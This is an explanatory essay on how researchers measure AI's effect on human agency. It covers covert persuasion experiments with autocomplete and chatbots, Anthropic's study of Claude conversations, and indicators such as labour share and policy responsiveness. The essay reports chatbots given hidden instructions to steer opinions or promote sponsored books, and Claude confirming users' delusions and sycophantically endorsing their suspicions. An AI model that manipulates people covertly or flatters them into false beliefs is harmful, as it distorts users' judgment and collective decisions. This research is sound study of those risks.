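Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up in a study of 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments. In one, people wrote about standardised tests in schools, and suggestions in favour of the tests moved their opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. People who read the same arguments as a list before writing moved less, so the information alone doesn't explain the shift. Even the 30 per cent or so who accepted none of the suggestions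 moved towards the assistant's side, even though they probably disagreed with it more than most to begin with.

In the other experiment, the researchers had recorded people's opinions weeks earlier. People who then used an AI assistant to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking moved towards the assistant's position, while people who wrote unaided did not. About three quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers did not measure whether the changes lasted.

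*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this can happen to people who believe they are in control. Writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had narrowed their options by selecting the ideas they considered.

Other everyday tools can have similar effects. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment with 2,004 people. Those who saw an AI summary above their search results reported opinions closer to its slant than those who saw no summary. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro secretly marked a fifth of an ebook catalogue as sponsored and had 2,012 people choose a book. When a chatbot only listed sponsored books first, 27 per cent of people chose one. When it had instructions to promote them, 61 per cent did, and only 22 per cent reported any bias.

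Salvi and colleagues also offered people a dollar in place of the book. About a third kept the book, whether or not the chatbot had promoted it. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about five percentage points among people whose chatbot had promoted books. Most of those who had kept their book therefore still preferred it to the dollar, though with so little at stake they had little reason to think hard about the choice.

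### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that people saw the slanted text. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion without guaranteeing this. They built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial one, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment and eight weeks during it. For a randomly chosen group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. At the end, some of the people whose chatbot had no such instructions had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

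Over eight weeks, an AI with covert instructions to argue for a position moved people's opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which the AI argued openly moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. If the survey had been a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the covert instructions by one point, though the one-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

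One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations with the people it was supposed to persuade, and 40 per cent of those people never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But even among people who did receive the argument, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 SD. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is much less persuasive than a conversation devoted to the issue.

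The open conversation moved people's opinions by about half a point on a five-point scale, roughly as much as the autocomplete suggestions had moved opinions on standardised tests. So unnoticed influence is not always weak. Williams-Ceci and colleagues' participants wrote about the issue while slanted text appeared, and they answered the survey soon afterwards. Velez and colleagues found something similar when they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to praise those platforms. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

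Covert persuasion also had drawbacks. Users of the covertly persuasive chatbot were slightly more likely to think it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it. In the bookshop experiment, instructing the chatbot to hide its promotion reduced the share of people who noticed any bias from 22 to 15 per cent, but it also reduced the share who chose a sponsored book from 61 to 41 per cent. A company that wanted to steer its users would have to accept a weaker effect in exchange for hiding it better.

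Velez and colleagues tested one issue and one deliberately restrained set of instructions, and they did not train a model to persuade, which could have made it more effective. Their result is a good guide to what would happen to a resident who uses the assistant for recipes and travel plans, but not to one who brings up the issue by asking directly whether the factory's smoke is dangerous.

### Do warnings help?

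Warnings seem to help more against open persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Telling some participants that people can instruct AI models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively, cut the change in their beliefs by about half. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), some of the 2,144 participants were warned that ChatGPT was biased against the party they supported. The strongest warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28 per cent, and the people who received it wrote longer and more argumentative replies.

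Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people about autocomplete's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but opinions shifted as much as they did without a warning. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. In the bookshop experiment, a warning and clear "Sponsored" labels reduced the choice of sponsored books only from 61 to 56 per cent, which could be chance. Perhaps warnings help when people have a claim to argue with, which a half-finished sentence doesn't give them, but this is a guess because the experiments used different warnings and topics.

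Warnings can also make AI less effective at correcting false beliefs. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT tried to correct beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. People who were warned kept more of these beliefs than people who weren't.

### Why a changed opinion is not yet a loss of influence

Opinions often change for good reasons, as they did in that experiment. Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that AI also weakened belief in conspiracy theories and other unfounded claims among 955 people, and that the effect was about as large when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. An indicator that counted every move towards an AI's position as disempowerment would include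 people whose mistaken or unfounded beliefs had weakened.

The effects of rival AI systems may also cancel out. Jakesch and colleagues' two assistants shifted opinion by about the same amount in opposite directions, so average opinion would have stayed roughly the same in a population divided evenly between them. Vargiu and Nai note that real campaigns contain many competing messages, which people can ignore. Competition offers less protection if the main systems lean the same way. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite early research in which the models' output on American political issues tended to lean left.

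Collective agency is people's ability to get institutions to act on what they want. Even a lasting shift of opinion in one direction would change what they want, but not necessarily that ability. Suppose the assistant persuades residents that the smoke is harmless. If the council would still close the factory as soon as the residents changed their minds, they have kept their influence over the council. But if the assistant's supplier can decide what the residents will want, the supplier is influencing the council through them. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to find out what determines the direction of the shift and whether it persists when residents get accurate information from elsewhere.

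### A two-point shift in a close vote

Small effects could still matter because more than a billion people use AI, and a few companies control the most popular chatbots. Naaman told Science News that to change the result of an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania".

Suppose the town holds a vote on extending the factory. Without AI, 5,100 residents would vote against and 4,900 in favour. The assistant persuades 2 per cent of the voters, or 200 people, to switch from against to in favour. The extension now passes by 5,100 to 4,900. The margin moves by four percentage points because each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other.

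The other 9,800 residents vote as they would have anyway. Each of the 200 remembers reading something sensible and reconsidering. A researcher would also struggle to see the effect, because an experiment comparing yes and no answers in two groups would need about 20,000 people, twice the town's electorate, to have a good chance of detecting a two-point difference.

The 2 to 3 points that Lin and colleagues measured were on a scale of support from 0 to 100, so they are not equivalent to the two points in this example. Moving everybody two points along that scale would carry about 2 per cent of voters across the middle if their ratings were spread evenly, but it would change hardly any votes if nearly everyone were close to 0 or 100. The overall shift also depends on how many voters are exposed. At the 21-point effect that Velez and colleagues found for an open conversation, one voter in ten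 would need to have such a conversation to produce a two-point shift overall.

Political advertising also sways a few voters, though Vargiu and Nai put a realistic estimate of its effect at less than one percentage point. Losing one close vote to a persuasive opponent is ordinary politics. It would be different if the assistant moved every vote two points toward its supplier's preferred side, because the supplier would win every vote it would otherwise have lost by less than four points. That pattern would be easier to detect than the effect on any single vote. As Velez and colleagues observe, covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could regularly ask it the same questions and look for changes in its answers.

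### The vanishing control group

These experiments can't show what years of using AI do to opinions, because most follow-ups lasted a month or less. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found effects after more than two weeks, but its comparisons involved about 50 people or fewer. Even if the effect of each conversation fades, repeated conversations might make up for it. If a monthly conversation added 10 points and 40 per cent of the accumulated effect survived each month, the total would level off at about 17 points. Velez and colleagues saw no such build-up in their weekly surveys, though their dose was small.

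What an experiment can reveal also depends on what the comparison group was using:

| Experiment | Comparison group | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Wrote without an assistant | The effect of a slanted assistant |
| Salvi and colleagues | Used ordinary search | The effect of a chatbot that promotes products |
| Velez and colleagues | Used the same chatbot without the hidden instructions | The effect of the instructions |

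Velez and colleagues asked whether a company could steer people by changing a chatbot's instructions. Their comparison suits that question, but it can't show whether the ordinary chatbot had already shifted opinions in both groups. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. The groups differed in what they discussed and whether they typed or spoke, but every group used ChatGPT.

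A trial of AI's long-term influence would need a group without access to AI for a year or more. It should record opinions before and after the period of access, on issues the researchers chose in advance. It should also test whether people's factual beliefs become more accurate, to separate learning from manipulation. Because effects on opinions don't predict effects on actions, it should also record what people sign, buy and vote for. Assigning access by town would be better than by individual, since people who avoid AI still talk to neighbours who use it.

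A control group without access to AI is becoming hard to find. AI now completes sentences in email and word processors and summarises search results, so people can encounter it without choosing to. They also read posts and messages that other people wrote with its help. Those who still avoid it probably differ from everyone else in age, work or trust in technology, so researchers can't treat them as a random sample. Paying people to give up AI would be expensive, and some would use it anyway.

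A trial needs many more participants if people in the group without access use AI anyway. With the precision that Velez and colleagues achieved, a trial would need roughly 5,600 people to reliably detect an effect of 0.034 SD. If a third of the group without access used AI, the difference between the groups would shrink by a third, and the trial would need about 12,700 people.

Companies could keep a partial control group by withholding each new feature from a small random share of users for a year. This would measure the effect of that feature, but not of the AI those users encounter elsewhere. Researchers could also compare people who use different assistants, so no one would have to go without AI. This would reveal a slant specific to one product but miss any slant that all the assistants share.

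## What do records of conversations with AI assistants show?

Researchers in the persuasion experiments chose the subject and usually gave the AI a side to argue, whereas people in ordinary use choose the subject themselves, and some want the assistant to tell them what to think or do. Companies' records of these ordinary conversations can show how often this happens, but they contain no control group.

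The main study of such records is *Who's in Charge?*, which Mrinank Sharma and three co-authors released in January 2026. It covers about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and one co-author worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

### What the study counts

The study calls people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. In its example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure them into putting the economy first when they care more about nature. It might draft a public comment that misstates their view, which they submit because they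 are short of time.

A transcript rarely reveals what somebody's values are. The study therefore mostly measures *disempowerment potential*, a feature of a conversation that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions, whether or not it did. Each kind of potential has a scale with four levels, starting at "none":

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant lets a small error pass | It supports questionable beliefs | It confirms delusions or invents information |
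| Value judgments | The user sometimes asks for its opinion | The user regularly asks it what is right | The user hands over moral judgment altogether |
| Actions | The user asks for advice on small decisions | The user regularly delegates significant ones | The user delegates decisions in many areas of life |

A small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as requests to fix computer code, and kept 110,233, or about 7 per cent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated these on each scale. If the potential for distortion was moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened. Finally, it described the behaviour in each conversation, and software grouped similar descriptions so that the researchers could study summaries without reading private messages.

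### How common is it?

The percentages below combine figures from the paper with those in Anthropic's own account of it:

| | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.4% | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | 0.5% | 0.05% | None detected |
| Actions | 0.9% | 0.02% | 0.018% |

Roughly 720 conversations contained signs that people's beliefs had actually been distorted, and 270 contained signs that their actions had been. In one group of about 50, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote or coached them on, and then regretted it. People who had adopted false beliefs mostly went on believing them.

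The rate varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with about 5 per cent for health and under 1 per cent for software development. An assistant that behaved exactly like Claude would therefore have a higher overall rate if more of its conversations were about relationships and fewer were about software.

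When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with what they already suspected, often about what someone else was thinking or feeling. It seldom invented facts. In many of the conversations about actions, users asked what to say to a romantic interest and Claude wrote the whole message, sometimes adding how many hours to wait before sending it. Anthropic describes people voluntarily giving up their judgment and Claude going along with it. This differs from persuasion by an assistant that argues for one side, because agreement pushes each user in the direction they were already going. Such agreement can seriously harm the user without giving the assistant's supplier any influence over what people collectively want.

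### Why did the rate rise?

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the researchers studied change over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In these conversations, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

Part of the increase came from users talking more about high-risk subjects, but the rate also rose within those subjects. The timing roughly matches the release of the Claude 4 models in May, though the rate climbed gradually over several months. *Who's in Charge?* does not identify a cause. Users may have grown more comfortable disclosing their troubles, or different people may have started giving ratings. Fewer people may also have complained about basic failures as Claude improved. If that removed half of the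 other rated conversations, the share with disempowerment potential would nearly double without any change in the conversations that had it.

Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general. A company that trained its assistant on such ratings could therefore encourage the behaviour without meaning to. The finding also fits the assumption in Oberman's model that approval rises with reliance. But users did not rate alternative answers to the same questions, so they may simply be more grateful for help with a personal crisis than with a spreadsheet.

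Users gave below-average ratings to conversations that showed signs of actual distortion of their actions or values, and above-average ratings to those that showed signs of actual distortion of their beliefs. Much of this difference follows from how the study defined distortion. It counted actions and values as distorted only if the user expressed regret or something similar, whereas a user could adopt a false belief and be pleased with it.

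The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training. They had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, then used the scoring model to select the best ones. The selected answers were about as disempowering as the average answer, so on these prompts the training signal neither encouraged such answers much nor discouraged them.

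### How far can we trust the ratings?

To check the AI ratings, one person rated 50 English-language conversations on seven scales. The scales covered the three kinds of potential and four conditions that might make harm more likely, such as emotional attachment to the assistant. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating as the person 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level unless the person had chosen "severe".

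A check of 50 conversations can't establish how many of the rare severe cases are real. Claude Opus 4.5 rated about 1 per cent of the conversations that passed the first screening as having severe potential for false beliefs. If it gave that rating wrongly to one in 200 of the screened conversations, about half of the severe ratings would be false alarms, and the check is far too small to detect an error that rare. The 0.076 per cent figure is therefore best read as a rough order of magnitude.

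The study is also limited by its use of Claude models to judge other Claude models. Suppose a resident asks whether the factory's smoke is dangerous, and Claude gives a reasonable answer that leaves out asthma. The screening instructions exclude simple requests for information. Even if the conversation passed screening, the model rating it might not know the local hospital figures, or might make the same omission. The study is therefore much better at finding users who believe that spies are following them than users who have been given incomplete information.

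Ratings of disempowerment potential also can't distinguish a loss of influence from willing delegation. A shy person who is happy to have help with messages may get the same rating as someone who can no longer write one alone. The ratings also have no human baseline. Friends, too, call people's ex-partners "toxic" after hearing one side of the story, and nobody knows whether they do it in more or less than 8 per cent of such conversations. Researchers could find out by using the same scales to rate people's replies on public advice forums.

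### Does finding no distorted values mean there were none?

Claude Opus 4.5 classified no conversations as showing actual distortion of value judgments, although 7,883 had moderate or severe potential for it. Its instructions required evidence that the user had adopted a value because of Claude, then expressed regret or discomfort about it and blamed Claude's influence. Since the study examined conversations one at a time, all of this evidence had to appear in the same transcript.

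Few people would meet these conditions even if distorted values were common. Somebody who realises after six months that they ended a marriage over standards that weren't really theirs is unlikely to reopen the old conversation and say so. The test also depends on regret, so it misses people who are content with their new values. The zero is therefore fairly good evidence that users rarely tell Claude at the time that it talked them into values they reject. It provides almost no evidence about the third dimension of power, in which the people affected don't object.

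The developers also couldn't confirm that the values test would detect a real case, because they found no genuine examples to adjust it with. They had adjusted the tests for beliefs and actions using a handful of such examples. The values test does seem to have flagged some of the conversations with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, since the study gives an approval rate for them.

Requiring regret makes more sense for values than for beliefs. Outsiders can check whether a belief is false, but calling a contented person's values inauthentic means overruling that person, which Lukes's critics accused him of doing. A better test would record what people care about before they start using an assistant for personal advice, and ask them again several months later. *Who's in Charge?* recommends user interviews, randomised trials and studies that follow people across many conversations.

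### What the definition leaves out

A resident might know about the asthma cases, object to the smoke and write her own letter to the council, only for the council's software to file it where nobody will read it. By the study's definition she is not disempowered, because her beliefs are true, her values are her own and her actions express them. If everybody in town were like her, the rate of disempowerment would be zero even though the residents had lost all influence over the council. The definition deliberately excludes cases in which people understand their situation and act on their values but get no response, so it can't detect a loss of collective agency or of control over the agenda.

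People can also rely on AI in their private lives without losing political influence. The people in a town might ask Claude to write their love letters while their council still answers to every vote.

In about 50 conversations, users had Claude write complete news articles, mostly on military or political subjects, and told it to make them undetectable as AI writing. The study classed this as a moderate risk to the users because they had delegated so much of the work. It didn't measure the effect on the public, because the people who later read the articles don't appear in the data.

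The sample may also leave out officials, since it covers only consumer accounts. For example, it probably wouldn't include a planner who assesses planning applications with software the council bought.

### Testing the assistants directly

Another approach is to give different assistants the same messages and compare their answers. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) did this with 25 models in *HumanAgencyBench*. They chose six behaviours that they thought would support people's ability to shape their own future, and had an AI model write 500 test messages for each. Another model scored each answer, starting at ten points and deducting points for specified faults.

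| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd personal value ahead of a benefit such as money | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a paragraph | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 34% |
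| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33% |

Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. For instance, if a user cared more about palindromes than money, the models tended to steer the user back towards money.

The test sends every model the same messages, so, unlike in conversation records, differences between the models' scores can't come from differences between their users. Claude 3.5 models scored about 90 per cent for maintaining social boundaries, but the Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 per cent. This makes it more plausible that changes in Claude contributed to the rise in mid-2025, although the factor that rose most in the records was users' vulnerability, which the test doesn't measure.

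The scores depend on a contestable idea of what helps people. An experienced user may prefer a quick guess to a clarifying question, and someone who asks for a decision may really want one. When 468 people rated some of the answers, they agreed with one another only weakly. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against treating the scores as a target. Each test is also a single message, but in the Claude records, most conversations with distorted beliefs got worse as they went on. Newer models have since replaced all those tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus.

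*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) tested whether advice serves the user's stated goal. Across 18 models and 230 invented situations, 7.8 per cent of answers replaced that goal with something else. In the situations designed as traps, the rate ranged from zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 37.7 per cent for the small model Llama 3 8B. This test comes closer to separating delegation from loss because it judges advice against the user's own goal.

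Anthropic expects other companies' assistants to show patterns like Claude's. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit of ChatGPT, supports this in part. In over 1,000 conversation turns, ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than the older ChatGPT-4o, but it still flattered users and rarely disagreed with them. Results also differed between the chat product and the version for software developers, and between tests of the same model at different times. Findings from the developers' version may therefore not apply to the product the public uses.

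### Who can check the findings?

Sharma and colleagues published their scales and instructions, so another company could run the same measurement on its own records. Outsiders can't repeat it on the December conversations, because only Anthropic had access to them, and even Anthropic may no longer have them all.

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, design studies of about 250,000 newer conversations. The groups wrote questions, and Claude answered them for each conversation. The groups received the resulting categories and percentages but never saw the conversations. Anthropic could object on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidentiality or accuracy, but could not stop the groups from publishing inconvenient results.

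None of the three repeated the disempowerment study, but the Stanford group's results are relevant to it. More than half of the conversations involved tasks that affected other people or were hard to undo. In nearly three quarters, people set the direction while Claude assisted, and they usually adapted what it wrote. So people often delegate important work and still direct it, at least as far as Claude can judge from a transcript.

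Anthropic acknowledges that, under this arrangement, a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories and nobody can catch the mistake by reading them. The groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude's data. WildChat holds over a million transcripts, the latest from May 2024, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). It can't help explain a rise that began after that date. OpenAI regularly publishes statistics on how people use ChatGPT, but these too are totals the company compiled.

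Researchers outside the AI companies can get conversation records directly from users. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of their own conversations, which they can donate to researchers. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected the histories of 300 users this way and also surveyed them. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) gathered 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, or about 280 per person.

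These projects studied other questions, but donated histories could fill some of the gaps in the Claude study. Researchers could follow one person through hundreds of conversations, read the text themselves and ask the person what happened next. At the rate found for Claude, a collection of 171,264 conversations would contain about 130 with severe potential for false beliefs. There could be fewer, because people who rely heavily on an assistant, such as those who call it "Master" or ask it whether to shower before breakfast, may be the least willing to donate their records.

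## Do society-wide indicators show whether institutions still answer to people?

Records of conversations with AI assistants describe individual users and can't show whether institutions still respond to people. Kulveit and colleagues proposed indicators for whole societies. They mostly named the quantities without defining them exactly or giving current values, so the methods of calculation below are only one possibility:

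| Indicator | How to calculate it | How it could change while people's influence stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Workers' pay ÷ value of output | A rise in oil prices increases profits but not pay |
| AI's share of GDP | Value produced by AI ÷ GDP | AI becomes cheaper |
| Share of major company decisions made by AI | Decisions left to software ÷ all decisions above a certain value | Managers let software reorder stock within limits they can change |
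| Share of widely consumed content made by people | Time spent on human-made content ÷ time spent on all content | An author dictates her memoirs to an AI system that tidies the prose |
| Complexity of legislation | Length, cross-references and reading difficulty | Parliament adds exemptions that small firms asked for |
| Role of AI in law and policy | Share of bills or rulings for which officials used AI | Clerks start using AI to check citations |

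Labour's share is the easiest to follow, because the United States has published it for decades.

### A decline that began before AI

Labour's share is what a sector pays its workers divided by the value of what the sector produces (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm Business Sector*, 2026). In nonfarm business, which covers most of the private economy, the share was 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026), the lowest figure since the series began in 1947. The highest was 66.2 per cent, in late 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026).

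The forecast of gradual disempowerment includes a falling labour share, but most of the US decline came too early for AI to have caused it. In a speech reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Federal Reserve official Barr said that the share had stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. GDN Online attributes the long decline to factors such as weaker trade unions and globalisation. An economist quoted in Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026) says that even the recent productivity gains predate AI.

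Weaker unions are a loss of collective agency, since workers who can't organise are less able to withhold their labour. So the falling share may partly reflect a real loss of influence that AI did not cause.

The level of the labour share also depends on how it is defined. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) gives 49.6 per cent for the same quarter, because it divides employees' compensation by the income of the whole economy. Neither figure matches the 60 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues describe as normal for over a century. A government that had decided to act when the share fell below half would have acted under only one of the definitions.

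Small movements mean little, because the Bureau revises its estimates. It first put the share for early 2026 at 54.1 per cent, the figure Hiring Lab reported, and later lowered it to 53.7. That revision of 0.4 percentage points is nearly half the fall of about 0.9 points over the year to the third quarter.

Even a large and well-measured fall in labour's share of income need not mean that workers have lost anything. If an economy produces 100 and pays workers 60, a new automated port that adds 10 to output and 2 to pay lowers labour's share from 60 to 56 per cent. The workers are slightly better off, and they can strike and vote as before. The share can also hold steady while most workers lose their leverage, because managers' salaries count as labour income. If a company dismissed 1,000 clerks and paid the savings to 50 managers, the share would not change.

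Labour's share is therefore better evidence of how much the economy pays for human work than of how much influence people have. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people partly because they need people, so a steep fall in labour's share would be a reason to check whether institutions are becoming less responsive.

### Counting what AI does

AI's share of GDP could fall even as people relied on it more. If companies used AI for five times as many tasks but the price per task dropped by 90 per cent, their spending on it would halve. Statisticians would also have to decide how to divide the value of AI-assisted work, for example between the AI and the architect who used it to design a building.

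The share of company decisions made by AI depends on what counts as making a decision. If that means giving final approval, and the law requires directors to approve every acquisition, AI's share of acquisition decisions will be zero even if the directors never read the papers. As in the planning office, override rates can't show whether the directors read them.

The indicator for content can give opposite results depending on whether researchers count articles or views. If 900 AI-written articles have ten readers each and 100 human-written ones have 1,000 readers each, people wrote 10 per cent of the articles but 92 per cent of what readers saw. Neither figure shows who chose what readers saw. If a recommendation system picked human-written articles that suited its owner, people would have written almost everything readers saw, but the owner would still have considerable influence over it.

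Legislation is concerning if it becomes so complex that citizens and their representatives can't understand it without AI, but length is a poor measure of this. A 40-page law on smoke might set limits that any engineer could check, while a one-sentence law could require factories to obey whatever limit an agency's AI system sets. The shorter law would score better on length but give residents less they could dispute.

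Some public trackers already follow AI's spread. *Tracking AI Influence*, a dashboard inspired by the idea of gradual disempowerment, collects related news and indicators of AI's influence over economic, cultural and social systems. People's influence has to be measured separately, because it does not necessarily fall when AI's rises. AI Control Tracker's *Tracking AI Control Progression*, an anonymous prototype, rates 12 AI systems in fields such as defence and finance on a six-stage scale. Because the scale starts at "our current dependence" on AI and ends at complete AI dominance, no result could show that people were in control.

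A tracker might also combine its indicators into one score, but somebody would have to decide how many pages of legislation equal one point of labour's share. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* faces this problem with its "capability-control gap", defined as AI's capabilities minus society's capacity to control them. It acknowledges that neither quantity has an agreed unit and treats the gap as conceptual shorthand.

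### Separating useful from harmful use

Counts like these don't separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them, as *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out. The post suggests combining the counts with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in the relevant sector. Interviews might show whether programmers who let AI write their code are building what they always wanted to, or no longer know how their own product works.

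The post also suggests self-reports, planted errors and formal measures of power, but notes that formal measures can mislead too. Someone given a remote control for the universe, but with its buttons unlabelled, would score as enormously powerful on a formal measure but could hardly use that power. Similarly, an artist who can carry out a particular idea has more control than one who picks the best of an image generator's outputs, even if the second has far more pictures to choose from.

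The conversation ratings in *Who's in Charge?* measure more than how often people use AI, but they cover only individuals. For institutions, *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for indicators of how often AI shapes important decisions and how much influence people retain. *Metrics to Track Human Influence*, an entry in a list of research gaps, likewise says comprehensive methods are still needed.

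Researchers could take a random sample of the AI uses that a tracker counts and check whether the people affected can change the terms. Two counties that both use AI for 80 per cent of their benefit decisions would have the same count, even if one had changed its eligibility rules twice after claimants complained and the other's supplier had refused every request for changes. The sample would still miss issues that claimants never thought to raise.

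### Does policy follow public opinion?

A more direct approach is to measure *responsiveness*, or how much an institution's decisions change when people's preferences change. An institution can be responsive or unresponsive whether people or software do its work, so a government that ran largely on AI could still be highly responsive.

In the best-known study, *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page used 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a proposed policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among the "affluent", at the 90th percentile of income (about $146,000 a year per household in 2012 dollars). They also recorded which powerful interest groups supported or opposed the change, and whether the government adopted it within four years.

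To separate the influence of the three groups, they fitted an equation of this form:

adoption = a + b₁ × (average citizens' support) + b₂ × (affluent citizens' support) + b₃ × (interest groups' support)

Adoption is 1 if the change happened and 0 if it didn't. Gilens and Page put the three kinds of support on a common scale, and each *b* estimates how much adoption varies with one kind when the other two stay the same. When the equation included only average citizens, b₁ was 0.64, which suggests considerable influence. When it included all three groups, b₁ fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups.

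In their model, if the other groups were neutral, a change had an 18 per cent chance of adoption when one in five affluent people supported it and a 45 per cent chance when four in five did. The chance stayed at about 30 per cent whether few or most average citizens supported the change.

Average citizens still often got what they wanted, because they often agreed with the affluent. Gilens and Page call this "democracy by coincidence". In Barry's terms, they had luck but little decisiveness.

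### What the critics found

The two income groups' preferences were so closely correlated (0.78) that it is hard to tell which group the government is following. Bashir (2015) tested how much this mattered by simulating data with the same correlation and choosing how much influence average citizens had. When he set their true coefficient at about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, Gilens and Page's method still estimated it at essentially zero in more than 20 per cent of trials.

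Bashir calculated that a true value of 0.41 was about 40 per cent as likely to produce the published result as a true value of 0.03. Someone who started out thinking the two values equally likely should therefore be about 71 per cent confident in the lower one. That is some evidence that average citizens had little influence, but much weaker than the original paper suggests. Gilens disputed the simulation.

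Bashir also found that when the two groups disagreed, average citizens got their way about as often as the affluent did. This contradicts the popular summary that the rich almost always win. But it doesn't show that average citizens had influence, because they were more likely than the affluent to want things to stay as they were, and most proposed changes fail regardless of who opposes them.

A newer objection comes from the political scientist Peter Enns, whose argument appears in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated”?* (2026). He says that Gilens's core result is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that exists within separate groups disappears or reverses when researchers combine them. An invented example shows how this could happen:

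| Type of proposal | Average citizens in favour | Affluent in favour | Proposals adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| More popular with the affluent | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| More popular with the affluent | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| More popular with average citizens | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| More popular with average citizens | 70% | 50% | 30% |

Within each type, the adoption rate rises by 10 points when average citizens' support rises by 20 points. But if we combine the two types, the adoption rate is 30 per cent whether 30, 50 or 70 per cent of average citizens are in favour, so average citizens seem to have no influence.

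The same figures also fit the view that only the affluent matter, because adoption rises steadily with their support for both types of proposal. We can't tell from the figures which view is right, since the two groups' support rises together within each type. We would need to know why proposals that the affluent prefer pass more easily. The affluent may have influenced the outcome, or those proposals may happen to suit interest groups or politicians.

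In similar analyses of Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, researchers have generally found that policy also follows the wishes of better-off citizens more closely, even though private money plays a smaller part in elections there. Enns's objection may apply to some of this work too, because he reports that other common measures of responsiveness can be equally misleading.

Gilens and Page's data all predate 2003, so modern AI cannot explain their result. A 2030 study that found average citizens had no influence would show a decline only if the same method had found more influence in an earlier period.

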